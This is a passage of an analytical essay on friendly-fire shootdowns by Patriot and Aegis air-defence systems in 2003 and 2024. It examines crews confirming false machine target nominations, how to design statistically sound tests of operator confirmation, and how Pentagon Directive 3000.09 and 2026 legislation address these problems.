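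The investigators put only part of the blame on him and found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. The RAF Board had also looked beyond the crew in the Tornado case, but it found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules, whereas the Navy found that people on Gettysburg had not carried out steps that would have prevented the shot.

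### Did the Navy's approach make a difference?

The Gettysburg investigation complicates the contrast between an Army that trusts machines and a Navy that trusts people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's preference for human decisions seems to have determined who chose to fire, but it did not make those people check whether their information was reliable.

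Kahn and colleagues are right that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress, whether an organisation tends to trust or distrust automation. Their labels fit the shootdowns less well. The Vincennes crew contradicted a correct display, while the Gettysburg crew relied on failing aids. Both were Navy ships with the same kind of system, so a Navy habit of scepticism cannot explain both errors.

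One shootdown also cannot show that the Navy's approach is no safer than the Army's. Houthi forces had tried to engage Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American warships had fought in the region. If the ships fired on even a quarter of those occasions, two wrong shots would be a much smaller share of the total than Patriot's two in eleven. But that share would depend partly on the number of enemy missiles, as it did in Iraq, and there is no public count of the friendly aircraft that the ships' crews had correctly left alone. A cruiser also has a larger crew than a Patriot battery and faces different weapons, so even a real difference in error rates could have causes other than doctrine.

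The case bears more directly on the Army's hope for a Fire Coordination Center, because Gettysburg already had the kind of command room to which Hawley compared the center. According to Shukla, the decision involved the captain and two of his officers, and the investigators faulted the rest of the team for not challenging it in time. A larger team is more likely to notice a mistake, but that helps only if whoever notices it speaks up before the launch and the captain listens.

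### Two unfinished inquiries from 2026

Later friendly-fire losses provide little evidence so far. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 1 March, Washington time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation and did not explain how the Kuwaitis had identified the jets.

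An American F-16 went down in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft was responsible. A full investigation is still open. That would be a mistake by an aircrew rather than an air defence crew. Both losses came amid missile and drone attacks, as the Gettysburg shootdown did, but these statements don't show whether a machine proposed the wrong target or a person chose it.

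### What recurs

The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the Super Hornet are the three losses with official accounts detailed enough to compare.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft was doing | Starting its descent to land | Returning to its carrier | Approaching its carrier |
| What the crew took it for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
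| IFF | No reply, probably a fault in the aircraft | No failure reported | Faulty on the ship |
| View of the airspace | No data link of the battery's own | Units shared and reinforced an error | Several links and sensors degraded |
| Source of the missile label | Computer | Computer | Unclear |
| Decision to fire | Taken by the crew | Disputed | Taken by the captain |

All three aircraft were on their way home, which may not be a coincidence. A returning aircraft often flies towards the base or ship being defended and descends as it gets close, so defenders who expect an attack can mistake part of its path for one. The Super Hornet crews had also turned off their electronic warfare equipment, as crews routinely do before landing.

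The crews also expected missiles. Patriot crews were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop them, and Gettysburg's crew had been fighting them for hours. In each case the people firing believed they were defending themselves or something close by, so waiting seemed dangerous.

Missing IFF replies contributed to at most two of the losses, since no public account reports a failure in White's aircraft. They are also not enough on their own to cause a shootdown. At eleven failures a day, Gettysburg's IFF would have failed more than 70 times in the preceding week, but the ship had not fired on a friendly aircraft. Other conditions on 22 December included a recent attack, a changed flying plan, a new watch and the belief that everyone had landed.

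Automatic firing may have launched the missiles that killed White, but people decided to shoot at the Tornado and the Super Hornets. Requiring a person's consent would have changed nothing in those two cases, because the person was already convinced that the target was a threat. The false information also differed between shootdowns. The Patriot crews saw wrong symbols, whereas Gettysburg's crew may have seen only an unknown track and drawn the wrong conclusion.

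The closest match is that the crews did not know about faults in their own equipment. The training of the Patriot crews in Kuwait had not covered the known faults in the system's classification software. On Gettysburg, the faults were recorded in the ship's log, but the sailors who took over the consoles did not know about them. In both cases, knowing about the faults would have made a hostile or unknown symbol less convincing to the crew.

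## What the case implies for testing weapons that need operator confirmation

A defender of operator confirmation could fairly object that the 2003 shootdowns are poor evidence about it. Patriot could fire without anyone's approval, and may have done so on 2 April. Its crews were also poorly prepared. Neither problem should arise with a weapon that cannot fire until a well-prepared operator approves the target.

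### What carries over to confirm mode

The objection is partly right about the record. In confirm mode, an order to ready the launchers would not have released the queued engagements on 2 April, and no crew would have had to intervene in time to stop an automatic shot at a spurious track. We also can't infer anything about confirm mode from the rate of two wrong engagements in eleven, because most of the eleven were automatic engagements of real missiles.

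The Tornado shootdown is still relevant because, according to the RAF Board, the crew decided to fire. They would have had the same reasons to believe the symbol in either mode.

A crew that trusts the computer and approves every proposal in confirm mode fires at the same targets as automatic mode would, slightly later. Hawley concluded from his 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also writes that for about 20 years such weapons had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and that officials would insist a system met this requirement even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

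Another reason was that the crew had little information of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer mislabels one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as a missile, and that an operator working from separate information would also misjudge one in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one aircraft in a million. If the operator instead looks at the same data as the computer and accepts half of its mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 2,000. That makes the shared error 500 times more likely, even though a person approves every shot in both cases.

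Confirm mode does not give the crew more time, either. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A crew facing a missile also has to act to save itself, which puts pressure on it to approve the shot.

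The point about poor preparation is weaker than it looks, because the Army knew after 2003 that its crews had been badly prepared and still tested Build 6 with soldiers who had not reached their training objectives. Hawley reports that training had improved by 2017, with instructors teaching trainees to query the system to check its classifications and lessons including incidents like those in Iraq. But courses were not substantially longer, and operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. Anyone who relies on well-prepared operators to make confirm mode safe needs evidence that the army in question has such operators.

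### The conditions to reproduce

Testers need to measure the probability that a crew confirms a false nomination, which is one minus the rate at which the crew rejects false nominations. They also need to count how many real threats the same crew refuses.

The two shootdowns suggest when to measure it.

| Condition | What happened in 2003 | How testers could create it |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | The Tornado's transponder did not answer | Silence the transponders of some simulated friendly aircraft |
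| Lost communications | The battery that fired on the Tornado had no link of its own to battalion | Cut the crew's voice and data links during a shift |
| Reports that reinforce one another | Several units agreed that the F/A-18 was a missile | Show the same false track to two linked batteries |
| A feared attack | Crews believed that a missile was seconds away | Mix in simulated real missiles, and aim some false ones at the crew's own position |
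| Ordinary crews | The Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions | Choose crews by lot, with no extra preparation |
| Unannounced surprises | Crews had trained on expected attacks | Tell crews that the test is about something else |

The second and third conditions need separate scenarios because a battery that has lost its links cannot receive misleading reports from its neighbours. A battery could also do well in one scenario and badly in the other.

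Fear is the hardest condition to create, because soldiers in a simulator know that nothing will hit them. Testers can penalize hesitation, for example by ending a crew's run in front of its commander if it lets an enemy missile through. That is still far milder than what the crews in Kuwait faced, so crews will probably perform better in the test than they would in combat.

Errors surprise a crew less as it learns to look for them. Testers should therefore spread the trials across many crews, so that each crew sees only a few. They should also hide the false nominations among a much larger number of correct ones.

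Like the Build 6 test, a test with ordinary crews may be a poor way to judge the software, but it does measure how often the force would shoot at friendly aircraft if it went to war with its present crews. To find the cause of a bad score, testers could record which checks each crew made before deciding, and show some crews the same tracks without the computer's label. If those crews reject far more of the tracks, the label is causing many of the errors.

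### How many trials it takes

Suppose that a crew confirms each false nomination with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a wrong confirmation is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If crews confirm no false nominations in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate is 9.5%, so crews that would confirm one false nomination in eleven could pass such a test by luck. A hundred trials without an error lower the bound to about 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, or 473 if the crews make one error.

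A test this strict will also fail some good crews. A crew with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would complete 299 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would do so about 74% of the time. To give good crews a fair chance of passing, testers have to plan more trials and allow a few errors.

All these figures assume independent trials, but results from the same crew are correlated. A crew has the same training, habits and commander in every trial, so if it accepts one false track, it is more likely to accept another. The within-crew correlation, *r*, measures this. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the crew's next one, and 1 if all the crew's results are the same. The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew.

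If 30 crews each complete ten trials, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 300 trials therefore give about as much information as 107 independent ones. If the crews make no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.8% instead of 1%.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound if none goes wrong |
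|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 299 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 84 | 10 | 840 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many trials with the same 30 crews barely helps. Suppose that nine crews in ten never confirm a false nomination and the tenth confirms one in five. The force as a whole then confirms 2% of false nominations. But a random sample of 30 crews has about a 4% chance of including none of the weak ones, in which case more trials with those 30 will never reveal the problem.

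The correction is approximate and, for a test without errors, rather cautious. If error rates vary among crews according to a beta distribution, the same 300 clean trials give a bound of about 1.8%. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A test with no wrong confirmations can't show whether errors cluster within crews, so testers would have to take the figure from earlier tests in which crews made mistakes.

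Eighty-four crews is a lot for one operational test. A battalion has at most six batteries, so if each had three crews on rotation, one battalion couldn't supply even 30. But the Army could run most of the trials without a special event, by putting false nominations into the simulator sessions that units already hold, across the whole force and without warning, and collecting the results over a year. That would also preserve the surprise better than a formal test.

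Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the machine wrongly identifies a friendly aircraft as a target. With 41,000 sorties, as in 2003, and a hypothetical rate of one such error per 1,000 sorties, crews that confirmed 1% of the errors would shoot down 0.4 friendly aircraft on average, and crews that confirmed 2.8% would shoot down about 1.1. If the machine made ten times as many errors, the same crews would shoot down about four and eleven. A programme therefore needs to measure the machine's error rate as well as the crews', in airspace like that expected in the next war.

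### Where the bound stops applying

The formula deals with bad luck in sampling. It gives no protection against testing the wrong thing.

The mix of conditions alone can greatly change the overall error rate. Suppose that crews confirm 0.5% of false nominations when their communications work and 20% when they don't. If communications are down in 5% of test trials, the overall rate will be about 1.5%. If they are down for half of the false nominations in a war, the rate will be over 10%, even though crews perform the same as in the test under each condition. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting each scenario separately, but each scenario then gets fewer trials. If they divide 299 independent trials evenly between the isolated battery and the batteries that reinforce one another's error, the best possible bound on the error rate for each is about 2%.

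Testers can also include only the false nominations they know how to make. An otherwise ideal Army test in February 2003 might have left out the ghosts that Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce, in which case a bound of 1% would not have covered them.

A bound measured one year is also evidence about the next only if the software and crews have not changed much. New software may make different mistakes or display them differently, and experienced operators leave, as many did just before the test of Build 7.

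### Confirm mode under Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

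The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its computer may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and suggest them to the operator, but the operator must decide which to engage. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits this description. Its automatic mode matches what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which people can override but doesn't need their approval to engage.

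The classification depends on who has the authority to choose, not how well they choose. A crew that approved every target the computer proposed would still be operating a semi-autonomous weapon. Policy can also move a weapon from one class to the other without any change to the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage.

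A weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets from senior officials. Three of them must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, but Patriot's automatic mode would rule out that exemption. Patriot would probably qualify for the directive's other exemption, which covers supervised weapons that defend occupied sites against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond.

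Before a weapon is fielded, these officials verify, among other things, that its displays, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" operators to exercise appropriate judgement. This requirement is close to the test that Patriot never had. The weapons that depend most on an operator's judgement can skip this review.

The services must still test exempt weapons realistically, certify that their operators have had suitable training, and review that training periodically. DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes and sets standards for test data. But certifying that operators have completed a course is weaker than demonstrating what they can do afterwards, and Patriot crews had also passed their evaluations before the invasion.

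Several provisions do address what went wrong in 2003. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. The tactical director apparently did not know this when he ordered the launchers to ready. The services must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, and the sudden concentration of radars and aircraft in Kuwait would probably have qualified. The definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, an improvement on the Army's test plans of the 1990s, in which soldiers' performance was secondary.

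The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong engagements and does not require measuring how often operators confirm false nominations. It requires that testing provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, and that the risk of hitting the wrong target fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. There is a good argument against setting one limit for every weapon, because a crew defending a city against a mass missile attack may have to accept more risk than the operator of a drone that can circle for an hour. But each programme could set its own limit, as the PAC-3 requirements did for erroneous engagements in the 1990s.

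### A larger job for a smaller test office

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about whether a person is involved at all, but human operators were present at both shootdowns in 2003. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no such rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive's 2023 revision, notes that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon leaves undefined.

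Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, raised an issue closer to the Patriot case when he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire against American servicemembers from autonomous or AI-enabled systems (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He requested an answer by 26 June. A useful answer would have to cover weapons in confirm mode, because a shootdown is just as deadly when an operator has approved it.

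*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and require weapons to record how they selected their targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses.

Those last two provisions would help fill the gaps that have made the 2003 shootdowns so hard to study. With records of what crews saw and of the false tracks they held fire on, analysts could estimate a wrong-confirmation rate from actual operations instead of relying on tests alone.

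The bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Collecting hundreds of trials from dozens of crews takes planners, analysts and simulator time, and the office would find it hard to require that many trials with a third of its former budget. The House version of the bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not settled the matter by late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong rules.

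The White House memorandum may lead to better testing methods. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard ways of testing AI for national security. They can keep the results classified, so the public may not learn whether the methods include scoring the operator. The memorandum's definition of controllability is not encouraging, because it refers to the ability to monitor and correct a system, which a crew can have without noticing when to use it.

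### Better crews or tighter limits

Hawley still sees a role for human supervision, and he sets three conditions for using highly automated weapons prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They must also build real expertise on difficult cases. The third condition concerns development. The military usually fixes a weapon's requirements early and leaves most serious evaluation until just before a deadline, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. If a test at that stage showed that crews confirmed 10% of false nominations, the programme's managers would probably promise better training and carry on. If an early prototype gave the same result, developers could still change the displays or how the crew and the computer share the work.

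Hawley points to organisations that perform reliably in complicated and unpredictable conditions, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They show that people can stay wary for years, but these organisations may be hard to copy. USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier when it shot down one of the carrier's own jets, so working alongside such an organisation is evidently not enough. Hawley thinks errors like those of 2003 will always be possible.

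Bode and Watts are more pessimistic in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They argue that computers have gradually taken over operators' tasks, leaving operators a "minimal but impossibly complex" role in which human control can become meaningless. To exercise real control, they say, an operator needs three things: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the system's choices. The crew that fired on the Tornado clearly lacked the first two. Bode and Watts call for new international law to make these conditions binding, and they warn that training is necessary but "not a panacea".

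Bode and Watts describe the operator's predicament convincingly, but they don't establish how often confirmation is a mere formality, because they chose their four detailed cases from systems involved in disasters. Crews that reject a false track, as Alpha Battery's officers seem to have done, cause no disaster and prompt no inquiry. A confirmation test would measure how often ordinary crews approve false nominations under pressure. Bode and Watts would be right about that weapon if crews approved most of them, whereas a rate near zero would mean that confirmation was working.

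A different response is to rely less on the crew and restrict where, when and at what the weapon may fire, so that an error endangers fewer friendly aircraft. A restriction that covers the Tornado's approach path works even if the crew is tired, badly trained and convinced that it sees a missile.

Bode and Watts object that air defence systems already operate within controlled settings and still have serious problems, and they consider the interaction between people and machines decisive. The Patriot case supports them up to a point. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, which was formally a strict limit, but this stopped protecting an aircraft as soon as the computer classified it as a missile. A limit based on place, height or time would not fail in this way, but the battery would still have to know where the aircraft is supposed to be, and a crew without communications may have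 an old plan.

Limits can also let real threats through, as the Air Force's ban on unapproved firing could have done if Iraq had launched more missiles. The tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles that the RAF Board wanted would have reduced this risk by leaving the defence against ballistic missiles unchanged, but they would have depended on accurate intelligence about Iraq.

I expect a limit of this kind would protect an aircraft returning to a known base by a published route better than a crew with a minute to decide would.

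The Army could test such limits without crews by running recorded flights of friendly aircraft, including ordinary descents to land, through the classification software and counting how many it classifies as missiles. Confirmation would then matter most for aircraft that the limits miss, such as one that is damaged, lost or diverted, and crews have the least information in those cases.
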